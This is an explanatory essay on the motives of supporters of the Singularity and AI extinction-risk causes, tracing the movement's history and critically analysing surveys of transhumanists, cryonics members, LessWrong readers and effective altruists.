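# Why people support the Singularity and extinction-risk causes: what supporters say about their motives

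## The Singularity, existential risk and how motives can be studied

The Singularity is a predicted point at which technology, especially machine intelligence, changes the world faster than people can foresee or follow. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Since the 1990s, both ideas have attracted largely the same members, donors and campaigners. Some supporters want machines more capable than humans to arrive soon because of the good they could do, while others want to delay them or make them safe first because they could kill everyone. Many people have held both positions, either at once or at different times.

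What supporters expect to happen bears on why they support the cause, and "the Singularity" has stood for at least three different expectations.

### Three predictions under one name

The oldest account comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who broke German codes alongside Alan Turing in the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called this runaway improvement an "intelligence explosion". People would then never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The film-maker James Barrat, in *Why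 a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that later writers usually leave out this condition.

The term "intelligence explosion" is still in use. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes the types by what the machines would improve: software alone, software and chip designs, or the whole production chain, including chip factories. New software takes the least time to produce, and new factories take the most.

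Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, was more interested in what would happen after greater-than-human intelligence arrived. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected it within thirty years, through computers, networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity because at that point "our models must be discarded". He traced the word to the mathematician John von Neumann, who, as a colleague recalled in 1958, had spoken of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history.

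The American inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised a version that concerns the pace of technology in general. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he defined the Singularity as a future period in which rapid technological change irreversibly transforms human life. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twentieth century amounts to about 20 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000, and the twenty-first to about 20,000. The second figure follows if each decade is counted at the speed it reaches by its end, which gives 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. It assumes that the doubling continues for the whole century. Kurzweil dates the Singularity to 2045, according to the glossary of the website LessWrong.

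In a 2007 essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the American AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people kept mixing together the ideas of Vinge, Kurzweil and Good. He argued that the mild versions of these ideas support one another but the strong versions conflict. Predicting a chess program's moves requires playing as well as the program does, so if Vinge is right, nobody can forecast a world run by smarter minds, and Kurzweil's curves become meaningless once such minds exist. If Good is right, progress will depart from those curves because machines will be doing the inventing at machine speed.

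People who expect smooth progress towards the Singularity have little reason to campaign and can sensibly focus on living long enough to benefit. But those who expect an intelligence explosion have strong reason to care who builds the first superintelligent machine and what aims they give it. A questionnaire that asks only about "belief in the Singularity" does not distinguish between these two groups.

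### Hope and fear of the same machine

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Under this definition, permanent stagnation of civilisation would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died early. Someone who cares only about people now alive can fear extinction, since it would kill those people too, but would need some further concern for the future to fear permanent stagnation.

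Bostrom ranked superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, high among these risks. He was also a leading transhumanist, someone who holds that people should use technology to extend life and surpass present human limits. These positions are compatible because both take seriously how powerful such an AI could be. A machine able to do all of science better than people could presumably find out how to stop ageing, but it could also end the species if its aims left no room for humans.

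In his IBM lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) had already named utopia and the extermination of the human race as the two possible results of the explosion. Vinge's essay described both. At best, he wrote, humans would become their own successors and could live as long as the universe lasts. At worst the human race would die out, and he was not sure that extinction was the most frightening possibility. He thought no government could prevent the Singularity, because the advantage to whoever got there first was too great. But he compared it to an avalanche, which small things can start, and said people could still set the "initial conditions". On that view, people who hope for the good outcome and people who fear the bad one would both have reason to work on those conditions.

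Some people moved between the two causes. Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In biographical notes from 1998, which Barrat found among Good's papers, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines. He had already seen the danger in 1959, but he came to think it more likely.

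Yudkowsky's reversal had more consequences, because he built an organisation around it. The *Timeline of the rationality community*, begun by Issa Rice, dates the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to November 1996, when Yudkowsky was seventeen. He then believed that people's sole responsibility was to produce something smarter than themselves, and he wanted it done as fast as possible. In autobiographical posts from 2008 he explained that he had assumed a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and then do it. He gave up that assumption in the early 2000s, concluding that a very clever mind can pursue almost any aim, so somebody has to give it good aims before it outgrows its makers. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, later described the purpose of his Singularity Institute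 as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

He could have changed his cause without changing his motive. Someone who wants the best for humanity will try to speed up AI if they believe it will be benevolent, and slow it down if they believe it will be indifferent. Whether someone wants AI faster or slower is therefore weak evidence of their motives.

### From the extropians to the protests

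The movement's organised history begins in California, where Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They chose the name as the opposite of entropy. The anthropologist Abou Farman writes in *Transhumanism* (2022) that cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, had already brought together space enthusiasts, biologists, science-fiction readers and computer scientists, and that many present-day futurists trace their first excitement to extropian gatherings. Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. The Extropy Institute was still operating in 2005, so Farman must be wrong that the Association emerged from its dissolution. By 2005 the Association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries. A later revision of its founding declaration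 lists reducing existential risks and preserving life together as urgent priorities.

The early circle was small. In September 1998 Vinge, Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and the programmer Hal Finney were arguing on one mailing list about whether humans could hope to understand posthumans (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). According to Rice, Yudkowsky's own list on superintelligence and existential risk opened in February 2000, and the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, followed in July. Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006. Yudkowsky used his posts there to launch LessWrong in February 2009, and the readers and writers around that site became known as the rationalist community.

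Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, took its name in 2011. Its early members gave mainly to global health charities, but a growing number came to regard AI as a larger problem. Many of them were longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

The argument reached the wider public in 2023. In March an open letter called on laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems for six months, and in May leading researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Protest groups such as PauseAI began forming that year, and their demonstrations have continued into 2026. These newer supporters often had no connection with cryonics, science fiction or mailing lists, so what was true of extropians in 1995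 may not be true of them.

### Motives, routes and other people's theories

A stated motive is the reason a supporter gives for supporting the cause. A route is how the supporter came to it, such as through a book, a friend, a website or an event. An attributed motive is one that an observer attributes to the supporter, who may or may not accept it.

Good's case includes an example of each. His stated motive for wanting the machine was human survival. His route, as he told a former pupil in a 1996 interview, was through artificial neural networks, computing systems loosely modelled on brain cells, which set him thinking about machines that learn. Barrat attributes a further motive to him, connecting the 1965 paper with his codebreaking. He suggests that a man who had seen computers help to defeat one mortal threat would look to a better computer to deal with the next, including nuclear war.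 A friend of Good's told Barrat that the war stirred Good's feelings, but the link to the paper is Barrat's own inference.

People who ask supporters about themselves often confuse how they found a cause with why they support it. MIRI's staff asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came into contact with the organisation and, separately, why they gave. Rice notes that four of them first found it through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length piece of fan fiction by Yudkowsky. That doesn't explain why they gave.

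The motives that others attribute to Singularity supporters tend to be less flattering than those supporters report. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay parodies an outsider who hears about the Singularity third-hand and dismisses it as "geek religion". The interviewer in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* came close to this when he compared Yudkowsky's beliefs with a geneticist's belief in the resurrection of Jesus. But he was comparing beliefs, and the claim that religious longing motivates Singularity believers needs separate evidence.

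Seven motives recur often enough to sort the evidence by:

- **Personal survival.** The supporter hopes to escape ageing and death, or fears that AI will kill him or her.
- **Care for people now alive**, such as children, friends or everyone on Earth.
- **Care for future generations**, including people who will never exist if humanity dies out.
- **Hope for a better future**, with less disease, poverty and drudgery or with greater minds. The supporter wants the transformation itself.
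- **Intellectual interest.** The questions are absorbing, whatever the answers.
- **Belonging and status.** The cause brings friends, work, or standing among people the supporter admires.
- **Distrust of AI companies**, which needs no view about the Singularity at all.

The same statement can fit several of these motives. A person could say "AI might kill everyone" out of fear for herself, for her children or for people living a thousand years from now, and a researcher would have to ask a further question to tell which.

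### Who answers, and how well they know themselves

Most surveys of supporters use self-selected samples, made up of whoever answers a questionnaire posted on a website or mailing list. Suppose a movement has 1,000 members, of whom 200 joined mainly to avoid dying and 800 out of curiosity. If half of the first group reply but only one in eight of the second, the organisers will receive 100 replies from each and report that 50% joined to avoid dying, when the true figure is 20%. A larger movement with the same response rates would produce the same error, but the larger sample would make the result look more reliable. Such surveys also miss nearly everyone who lost interest and left.

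Pollsters get a representative sample of a country by drawing people at random or weighting the answers. If young adults make up a fifth of the population but a tenth of the respondents, each young respondent counts double. Weighting corrects only for traits the pollster has measured, and the pollster must know how common those traits are in the population. There is no register of people who care about the Singularity or extinction, so a representative sample of supporters is much harder to get than one of the public.

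Even with a perfect sample, people can be wrong about their own motives, partly because memory is unreliable. Barrat dates Good's work on neural networks for IBM to 1960 and traces the idea of the intelligence explosion to talks two years later, but Good had already described the explosion in his IBM lecture of June 1959. If a careful biographer can get the order of events wrong in a well-documented life, a survey respondent's memory of why she joined a forum ten years ago deserves some caution.

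Respondents also tend to give answers that make them look good, to researchers and to themselves. Among people who admire altruism, it is more comfortable to say "I care about future generations" than "I am afraid of dying", and hardly anyone will select status as a motive. A low survey score for status is therefore weak evidence of how much it matters.

People also explain their choices with reasons they found afterwards. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason when asked to explain the choice. They had no access to the cause, so they offered a plausible one in good faith. Similarly, a supporter who joined because his friends had joined, and who learned the arguments later, may sincerely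 report that the arguments persuaded him.

The limits of supporters' own accounts don't make outside observers better judges of their motives. Observers can't see what caused the decision either, and they may have a reputation for scepticism to protect. Documents from the time of the decision reduce the reliance on memory. Acts that require sacrifice, such as a large donation or a change of career, show that a commitment is serious, but not whether supporters fear for themselves or for their grandchildren. Experiments can show which considerations change people's judgements, but usually in volunteers who have never joined such a cause.

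## Surveys of transhumanists and cryonics members

Transhumanist organisations were polling their members before LessWrong or effective altruism existed. They mostly asked what members believed, so readers have to infer their motives. Only two of the main surveys, a 2012 poll of transhumanists and a 2017 survey of cryonics supporters, asked for reasons directly.

### What the World Transhumanist Association asked its members

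James Hughes, a sociologist and the executive director of the World Transhumanist Association, surveyed its members three times in the 2000s. According to Hughes (2007), in *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue*, more than 1,100 members answered the first two surveys, in 2004 and 2005 (elsewhere he dates the first to 2003). About 45% of members lived in the United States, as did roughly the same share of respondents.

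One of his aims was to find ten statements that people could use to check whether they were transhumanists, so he picked the ten on which respondents agreed most. Five of them come close to a motive:

| Statement, 2005 survey | Agreed | Motives it could fit |
|---|---|---|
| People have a right to extend their abilities with technology | 95% | Hope for a better future; love of personal freedom |
| It would be good if people became many times more intelligent | 92% | Hope for a better future; intellectual interest |
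| My ethics favour the well-being of all sentient beings, including artificial ones | 81% | Care for people now alive; care for future generations |
| It would be good if people could live for hundreds of years | 80% | Personal survival; care for people now alive |
| I would consider uploading my mind to a computer if I could not stay conscious otherwise | 78% | Personal survival |

Only the uploading question is specifically about the respondent's own survival, and a person can accept a chance to survive without having joined a movement for that reason. The percentages are also high by design, because Hughes was looking for statements that united members.

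Members of the World Transhumanist Association differed widely in their politics. In *Politics of the WTA*, a message to the extropians' mailing list, Hughes (2006) rejected the charge that the Association was socialist by publishing members' own descriptions of their political views. In 2005, 22% chose some form of libertarianism or free-market liberalism, 17% some form of socialism or communism, and 12% said they weren't political. Another 10% favoured a political system that does not exist yet. A common political aim is therefore unlikely to explain why they joined.

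### Were the members who expected a cataclysm nihilists?

The Association released its third survey, the "Interests and Beliefs Survey", in January 2008. The next day, Reynolds (2008) attacked the results in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, a post on the blog of the Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that campaigns for limits on human genetic engineering. He was not surprised that 90% of respondents were male, but was surprised that almost a third predicted that emerging technologies would cause "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". He concluded that a large minority seemed happy to promote technologies that they expected to have dramatic and harmful results.

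Reynolds also noted that only 46% thought humans and posthumans, meaning people or minds enhanced far beyond present limits, could live together in one society and polity. He inferred that most members expected serious conflict between the two, and likened this to a 2001 warning by the bioethicist George Annas that one group would probably kill the other.

Hughes's survey isn't enough to support Reynolds's charge of nihilism. Members told the Association only that they expected the cataclysm. For the charge to hold, they would also have to think the cataclysm bad, believe that promoting the technology would help bring it about, and not mind.

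The members may not even have thought the change would be bad. "Cataclysm" ordinarily means a disaster, so an outsider would naturally read the statement as Reynolds did. But "abrupt" and "worldwide" also describe the Singularity as its admirers imagine it, and a respondent who expected machines to end disease within a few years might well have agreed with the statement. It combined speed, scale, violence and a date, and respondents could only answer yes or no to the whole.

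The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank that Hughes and Bostrom founded in 2005, later put nearly the same statement to its own audience, with the date moved to 2050. Of those who supported singularitarianism, 52% agreed, against 31% of those who did not (Hughes 2013, *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*). This is partial evidence that respondents did not take the statement to predict a plain disaster. If they had, singularitarians should have been less willing than others to agree, because they hope for a good Singularity and want to help bring it about.

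Hughes offers another explanation for the gap. He writes that some singularitarians are sure that every Singularity except their preferred one would be disastrous. Such people would agree with the statement because they read it as predicting a disaster, and fear would motivate their activism. There were also the 31% who expected the upheaval but didn't support the movement that looks forward to it.

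In the Association's 2005 survey, 94% agreed that people have a better chance of turning new technology to their advantage by being open to it than by trying to ban it, which suggests that many members wanted to steer the change. Someone who believes that bans fail and that the upheaval is coming anyway has a reason to get involved early, as Vinge argued. The IEET's *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions* (2009) takes a similar line. It concedes that nobody can see the future and proposes persuading people in power to adopt policies that make good outcomes more likely.

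The 46% figure is weaker evidence than Reynolds thought. The other 54% may include people with no opinion, since the Association let respondents answer "don't know" on at least its religion question. And people who doubt that humans and posthumans can share one polity may expect them to live apart peacefully, as nations do.

Some of the criticism is fair. Members who expect upheaval and still prefer openness to prohibition are accepting a risk on behalf of billions of people who never agreed to it. Some may be fatalists. In *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, Hughes warns that both utopian and apocalyptic thinking about technology can lead people to misjudge catastrophic risks and become fatalistic about reducing them. Reynolds acknowledged that respondents might not have thought through what their answers implied. The matter remains unsettled because no one asked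 the same members both whether the change would be good and whether anyone could prevent it. There is therefore little evidence that these members are "nihilists".

### Longer life and curiosity

In July 2012 Hank Pellissier, then the IEET's managing director, ran a 49-question online poll for nine days. Terasem Movement Inc., a non-profit that promotes greatly extended human life, paid for it, which helps to explain why so many questions concerned immortality. All 818 respondents described themselves as transhumanists (Pellissier 2012, *Transhumanists*), and 90% were male, 85% were white and 55% were under thirty.

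In his first report on the poll for the IEET, Pellissier thanked two futurists, David Orban and Alex Lightman, for spreading the word. Together they had 20,510 friends, followers and subscribers on social media, with an unknown number counted twice. The website of *H+ Magazine* made the poll its feature article, and the IEET announced it too. Amara Angelica, the editor of Kurzweil's website KurzweilAI, refused to post a link because she had doubts about privacy and about Pellissier's methods.

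So the poll reached people who followed futurists on social media, and probably missed many who came to transhumanism through Kurzweil. Pellissier's remark that "most transhumanists are young" is therefore hard to accept, because people on social media in 2012 were mostly young. He was sixty, and was surprised that respondents in their twenties cared so much about death.

When asked for their top ambitions, 85% of respondents chose brain enhancement, 85% maximising their health, 80% radical life extension and 72% immortality. Ending war (69%), oppressive governments (68%), environmental destruction (61%) and social inequity (61%) came next, well ahead of colonising the Moon (35%). Respondents could choose as many ambitions as they liked, so the results don't show which ones they would give up for others. Self-improvement and longer life had slightly wider support than helping humanity, but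 most respondents wanted both.

Pellissier also asked respondents for their main reason for wanting immortality. Curiosity was chosen by 53%, challenges they wanted to tackle by 44%, and more pleasure by 25%. These add up to more than 100%, so some people gave more than one "main" reason. Fear of death isn't among the answers he reports. Respondents who chose curiosity were explaining why they wanted immortality, which may not be what drew them to transhumanism.

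The respondents did not all have the same motive. While 76% wanted immortality, 8% did not because of boredom, 5% because of overpopulation and 4% because they wanted to reach an afterlife. In many of the written comments, respondents objected only to the word "immortality". They wanted to stop ageing, or to live as long as they chose and then die. One respondent cared more about improving social conditions on Earth and thought a hundred years was a good age. Another called the wish for immortality "pretty selfish" because it took no thought for future generations.

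Cryonics supporters have a more obvious interest in personal survival. In July and August 2017 Melanie Swan invited them to answer 37 questions through email lists, forums and social media, and the Russian cryonics company KrioRus translated the questionnaire for its members. Swan (2019), *Worldwide Cryonics Attitudes About the Body, Cryopreservation, and Revival*, reports 316 responses, 81% of them from men. It gives the share already enrolled with a cryonics provider as 88% in one place and 70% in two others, perhaps because not everyone answered every question. Since Swan puts worldwide enrolment at about 1,200, even the lower figure would mean that she reached nearly a fifth of everyone enrolled. Few surveys of supporters reach so large a share. The enrolled respondents had also paid to act on their views.

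She asked outright why they had considered or joined cryonics, and let them give several reasons:

| Reason for cryonics | Share |
|---|---|
| The possibility of future revival | 74% |
| Life is good, and more is better | 72% |
| More time to do things | 49% |
| Death is inhumane | 47% |
| Revival may be technically feasible | 45% |
| Support for cryonics research | 38% |
| Fear and uncertainty of death | 32% |
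| Curiosity | 31% |

The most common answer hardly counts as a motive, because revival is the purpose of cryonics. The second most common was a statement of enjoyment, which more than twice as many people chose as chose fear. Still, a third of these respondents chose fear when Swan included it in the list.

Later in the questionnaire, Swan asked respondents why they would like to be revived. Experiencing the future world was a reason for 89%, and curiosity for 58%, nearly twice the share who had given curiosity as a reason for cryonics itself. Going on enjoying life with others was a reason for 48%, and contributing to other people's lives for 44%. The same people gave different motives because the question had changed, which is a reason to be wary of ranking motives across surveys that asked different questions.

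Ben Best, then president of the Cryonics Institute, collected answers to a related questionnaire on his website. By April 2008 it had 2,611 respondents (*Life Extension Values Clarification Survey Results at 30-April-2008*, 2008). Those who rated their current enjoyment of life on a scale from 0 to 10 gave it an average of about 7. That fits the idea that people want more life because they like the life they have, but doesn't prove it. Best had no comparison group of people uninterested in living longer, and his respondents included sceptics, such as the 717 who thought science would never restore people over seventy to their prime.

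Half of Swan's respondents thought the first revival might happen between 2075 and 2100, at least thirty years after Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, so cryonics supporters aren't simply Singularity believers who want to be present for it.

### Religious hope

Most respondents in these surveys were not religious. In Pellissier's poll 81% said they were not religious, and in Swan's 68% called themselves non-religious and only 6% religious. In the World Transhumanist Association's survey, 62% were atheist, agnostic or otherwise secular, while 24% were religious or spiritual in some sense. Yet 93% of its respondents expected progress to come from human accomplishment rather than from divine intervention, grace or redemption.

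That last question makes respondents choose between accomplishment and redemption, but some believers would reject the choice because they think the two can be the same thing. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, incorporated in Utah in 2006, holds that human science may help bring about the resurrection and immortality that Mormons already hope for. It had 120 members at the end of 2010. That year's survey found that 77% of them belonged to The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints and 77% were theists (Mormon Transhumanist Association, 2011).

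The Mormon Transhumanist Association has surveyed its members often, and its announcements give both the number of members and the number who answered. Half of the members replied for 2011 (Mormon Transhumanist Association, 2012), and 91 of 255 replied for 2012. The figures for 2013 and 2014 come from the association's *2013 Member Survey Results Summary* (2014) and from Mormon Transhumanist Association (2015).

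| Survey year | Members | Replies | Share replying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 143 | 71 | 50% |
| 2012 | 255 | 91 | 36% |
| 2013 | 379 | 96 | 25% |
| 2014 | 481 | 66 | 14% |

As the group more than tripled in size, the number of replies hardly changed and then fell, so the later results may describe a committed core. This also makes the trends that the organisers report harder to interpret. Between 2011 and 2012, the share of economic progressives fell from 41% to 32%, which could mean that newcomers were more conservative or that progressives had stopped replying.

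None of these announcements mentions a question about why people joined. The group asked about religion, politics, demographics and satisfaction with the association, and in 2013 and 2014 about the nature of God, the problem of evil and consciousness. Religious hope is a reasonable but unconfirmed inference about the motives of people who hold both sets of beliefs. Some may have been transhumanists first and joined to find company among fellow Mormons. The share who considered the association highly important to them rose from 25% to 33% in 2012, which suggests that belonging mattered to at least some. Scholars separately dispute whether transhumanism itself resembles a religion.

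### Concern about risk before AI became a public worry

The movement's leaders wrote about extinction early. The *Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2003), published by the World Transhumanist Association, discusses whether future technologies could wipe out humanity and how to reduce the danger. *Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2003) says transhumanists need not be optimistic about technology, and lists global security as a basic condition of the transhumanist project. In March 2005 the Association's board unanimously adopted a statement on AI (reprinted in First Things, *Should Machines One Day Be Given the Right to Vote*, 2005). The board supported more capable AI for the benefit of humanity, and said that any system powerful enough to pose a risk must have adequate safeguards.

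It is harder to say whether ordinary members shared this concern, because hardly anyone asked them. The "cataclysmic" question can't be used to measure worry, for the reasons already given. Pellissier asked respondents what they predicted for the next 50 to 100 years. About 57% chose accelerating progress followed by the Singularity, and under 4% chose extinction. The answers add up to 100%, so each person evidently picked one outcome. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 30% and the chance of a good Singularity at 60% would have picked the Singularity, and the survey would not have recorded their worry. Anyone who expected the Singularity to cause extinction had to choose between the two answers.

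The IEET's survey of its audience is the most direct evidence. Hughes reported in 2013 that every group of respondents, whatever its view of transhumanism or the Singularity, wanted the institute to give reducing global catastrophic risks a higher priority. The respondents followed a think tank that already worked on such risks, and the phrase covers pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. Hughes took the result as a mandate to discuss AI in particular. He asked whether his readers would support international police action against unsafe AI, like that attempted against other weapons of mass destruction, and whether the internet should have off-switches to contain a dangerous system. He was uneasy about both ideas, because such police action had led to the invasion of Iraq and off-switches would give governments like China's more control over the internet.

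## Surveys of LessWrong readers and effective altruists

LessWrong readers and effective altruists have answered surveys about themselves for well over a decade, as AI went from a speculative worry to a public one. Their answers therefore show change over time, which the transhumanist polls mostly don't. But the survey organisers, too, seldom asked people why they cared. They asked how readers found the community, what they expected to happen and which causes they rated highest.

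### Who took the LessWrong census

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, ran the early LessWrong censuses. The 2011 census drew 1,090 responses, 89% of them from men, and half the respondents were 25 or younger. The 2012 census drew 1,195 responses, and the number peaked at 3,083 in 2016. According to *2022 Survey Results*, it fell to about 300 in 2017 and 61 in 2020, then rose to 186 in 2022. Screwtape, a pseudonymous organiser of rationalist meetups, has run the recent censuses and collected 558 responses for 2023 and 279 for 2024.

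The 2024 figures are the newest. Screwtape's *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* invited responses until early January 2026, but LessWrong's *Surveys* index still listed no results for it in June 2026.

Even in the good years, the census missed many people. In 2012 a reader counted 1,390 accounts that had written at least ten comments, but only about 600 respondents had ever commented. So more than half of the regular commenters had either left or not answered. Alexander knew people who built their lives around the community and hadn't heard of the census until he told them. He estimated that about 500 of the 2012 respondents had also answered in 2011, 400 had been around in 2011 but hadn't answered, and 300 were new.

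The share of respondents who had read nearly all of the Sequences, the long series of essays by Yudkowsky on which the site was built, rose from 23% in 2011 to 41% in 2024. The community may have become better read, but Screwtape suspects that at least part of the rise came from casual readers no longer answering the survey.

| | 2011 | 2012 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,090 | 1,195 | 558 | 279 |
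| Median age | 25 | 26 | 29 | 31 |
| Found the site through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story | 18% | 22% | 29% | 22% |
| Found it through another blog | 24% | 24% | 26% | 28% |
| Found it through a friend | 11% | 12% | 11% | 13% |
| There since the Overcoming Bias days | 28% | 22% | 8% | 8% |
| Work or study in AI | 4% | 3% | 16% | 15% |
| Consequentialist in ethics | 62% | 62% | 64% | 62% |
| Signed up for cryonics | 4% | 4% | 5% | 5% |

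The blog figures for 2023 and 2024 include Alexander's blogs, Slate Star Codex and Astral Codex Ten, which later censuses counted separately. The percentages for those two years leave out people who skipped the question, so differences of two or three points are not meaningful.

### How readers arrived

Most readers found LessWrong through something they were reading for pleasure. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, the fan fiction that also led some donors to MIRI, is the largest single source in the recent censuses, although Yudkowsky finished it in 2015. Screwtape wondered whether this lead came from people who had joined while Yudkowsky was still writing the story, but it also came first, with 22%, among 2023 respondents who had been in the community for five years or less. Among the 42 people who had arrived within a year of the 2024 census, eight came through the story and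 nine through Alexander's blogs.

In 2011, one person out of 1,090 credited a class in school with bringing them in. Effective altruist websites accounted for only 5% in 2024.

The story is about a boy who applies the scientific method to magic. A reader who follows it to LessWrong probably wants more of the same, and then finds many arguments about AI. For that reader, intellectual interest would come before any fear of extinction. The blog referrals fit this explanation, since the blog that sent the most readers in 2011 was Common Sense Atheism. But someone could also read the story for fun, be frightened by an essay linked from it, and stay because of that fear.

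Screwtape's 2023 survey gives some direct evidence of what keeps people on LessWrong. He asked respondents to write down the best thing about the site, and noted that good discussion, smart people, AI content, learning new things and "the community of people like me" came up often. AI content also came up often as the worst thing. When he asked for the most important community in their lives, 40 people named their family, 33 the rationalists, 16 effective altruism and five AI safety.

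In 2024, about 35% of respondents had been to a LessWrong meetup, 13% had definitely found a job or an employee through the community, and 9% had been in a romantic relationship with someone they met through it. These connections give people reasons to stay involved that don't depend on whether the arguments about AI are right, though this doesn't mean the cause is a pretext for a social life.

### What they expected, and what they feared

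In 2011 the median respondent expected the Singularity in 2080, up from 2067 in 2009. A quarter of the 2011 answers were before 2050 and a quarter were after 2150. Alexander worried that a question earlier in the survey, which mentioned the year 2100, had pulled the answers towards that date. He changed the order of the questions after 104 responses and found no significant difference.

The median date was 2040 in both 2023 and 2024. Screwtape discarded a few answers that were in the past or after the year 3000, but this didn't change the median. Most of the shift to earlier dates came between the 2016 and 2022 censuses. The median date in 2022 was earlier than the dates three quarters of respondents had given in 2016. AI progressed rapidly in those years, but the census also lost most of its respondents, and those who left may have been the ones who gave later dates.

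The shift made fear for oneself and one's friends, a weak reason to care in 2011, a strong one by 2024. The typical respondent of 2011 was 25 and would be 94 in 2080, so he would probably not live to see the event unless medicine improved a great deal. The typical respondent of 2024 was 31 and expected it in 2040, at age 47. (The ages and dates are medians of two separate questions, so they don't describe any particular person.)

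Fewer readers saw AI as the greatest threat than the site's reputation would suggest. In 2012 Alexander asked which disaster was most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100, and he had asked a similar question in 2011.

| Most likely catastrophe | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 18% | 23% |
| Unfriendly AI | 17% | 14% |
| Nuclear war | 14% | 13% |
| Environmental collapse | 13% | 15% |
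| Economic or political collapse | 12% | 12% |
| Natural pandemic | 8% | 8% |
| Nanotechnology | 4% | 4% |
| Asteroid | 4% | 4% |

In 2012, about six in seven readers of LessWrong, which was founded by the best-known writer on the dangers of AI, picked something other than AI or gave no answer. One commenter thought in 2011 that such a result looked bad for the Singularity Institute. Another replied that if nearly everyone had picked AI, outsiders would have called it groupthink.

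Alexander's question is also a poor guide to concern about extinction. A pandemic might be the most likely way for nine in ten people to die, but the survivors could rebuild. Most respondents in 2012 thought a hostile superintelligence was less likely, but it might leave no survivors. Someone who cared most about humanity's future could reasonably answer "pandemic" and still give all their money to work on AI.

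I can't compare these rankings with later ones, because the 2023 and 2024 censuses dropped the question.

They still asked how likely such a catastrophe was. In 2011 and 2012 the median respondent gave humanity an 80% chance of reaching 2100 without one, which implies a 20% risk. In 2024, after Screwtape reworded the question, the median estimate of the risk was 30%.

### Money

In 2012 Alexander asked respondents how much they had given in the past year to the Singularity Institute or the Center for Applied Rationality, a related non-profit that teaches reasoning. The average was $309, but at least three quarters of those who answered had given nothing. A few large donors probably gave most of the total, about $297,000 across 961 respondents. The figures overstate giving to prevent extinction, because the question combined an organisation working on AI risk with one running workshops.

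The same respondents gave an average of $13 to charities that work on ageing. If they had given mainly in the hope of escaping death, one would expect a larger figure. But some of them may have thought that a friendly superintelligence was the best available cure for ageing. A gift to the Singularity Institute would then serve both purposes, so the amounts don't distinguish between the two motives.

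In the newest results, from 2024, the median respondent had given $300 to charity of any kind, and 18% had at some time given to Lightcone, the organisation that runs the LessWrong website. The results don't show how much readers give to reduce existential risk.

### Effective altruists who changed their minds

The EA Survey, conducted by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, is the best record of how effective altruists' support moved from global health towards AI. *EA Survey 2024* covers both the causes respondents favour and how they got involved.

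Respondents in 2024 gave their highest ratings to AI risk and global poverty. Global poverty was well ahead in 2015, but AI risk has since caught up. People more deeply involved in the movement have also tended to favour AI and other long-term causes more than newcomers have.

An average can rise without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 500 people rate AI risk at 5 out of 5 and another 500 rate it at 3, for an average of 4. If 300 of the second group stop answering the survey, the average rises to about 4.4. This could have happened, because roughly 40% fewer people answered in 2024 than in 2022.

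In the 2019 survey, 42% of respondents said they had changed the cause they focused on since joining effective altruism, and most of those had moved towards the long-term future. The people who moved that way must have had at least partly different reasons for joining and for supporting work on extinction. Someone who joined because children were dying of malaria and now works on AI might have adopted new values that give weight to people not yet born, or might have kept the same values and come to believe that AI could kill those children.

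In a 2023 supplement to the survey, Rethink Priorities asked how likely people were to have joined if the movement had not backed their favourite cause. Of those who answered, 57% thought it at least probable that they would have joined anyway. This is consistent with people wanting to do good in general and then looking for the best way to do it. A large minority were doubtful, and the particular cause may have been what attracted them. The question is hypothetical, however, and effective altruists admire impartiality about causes, so some may have said they would have joined anyway because they would like it to be true.

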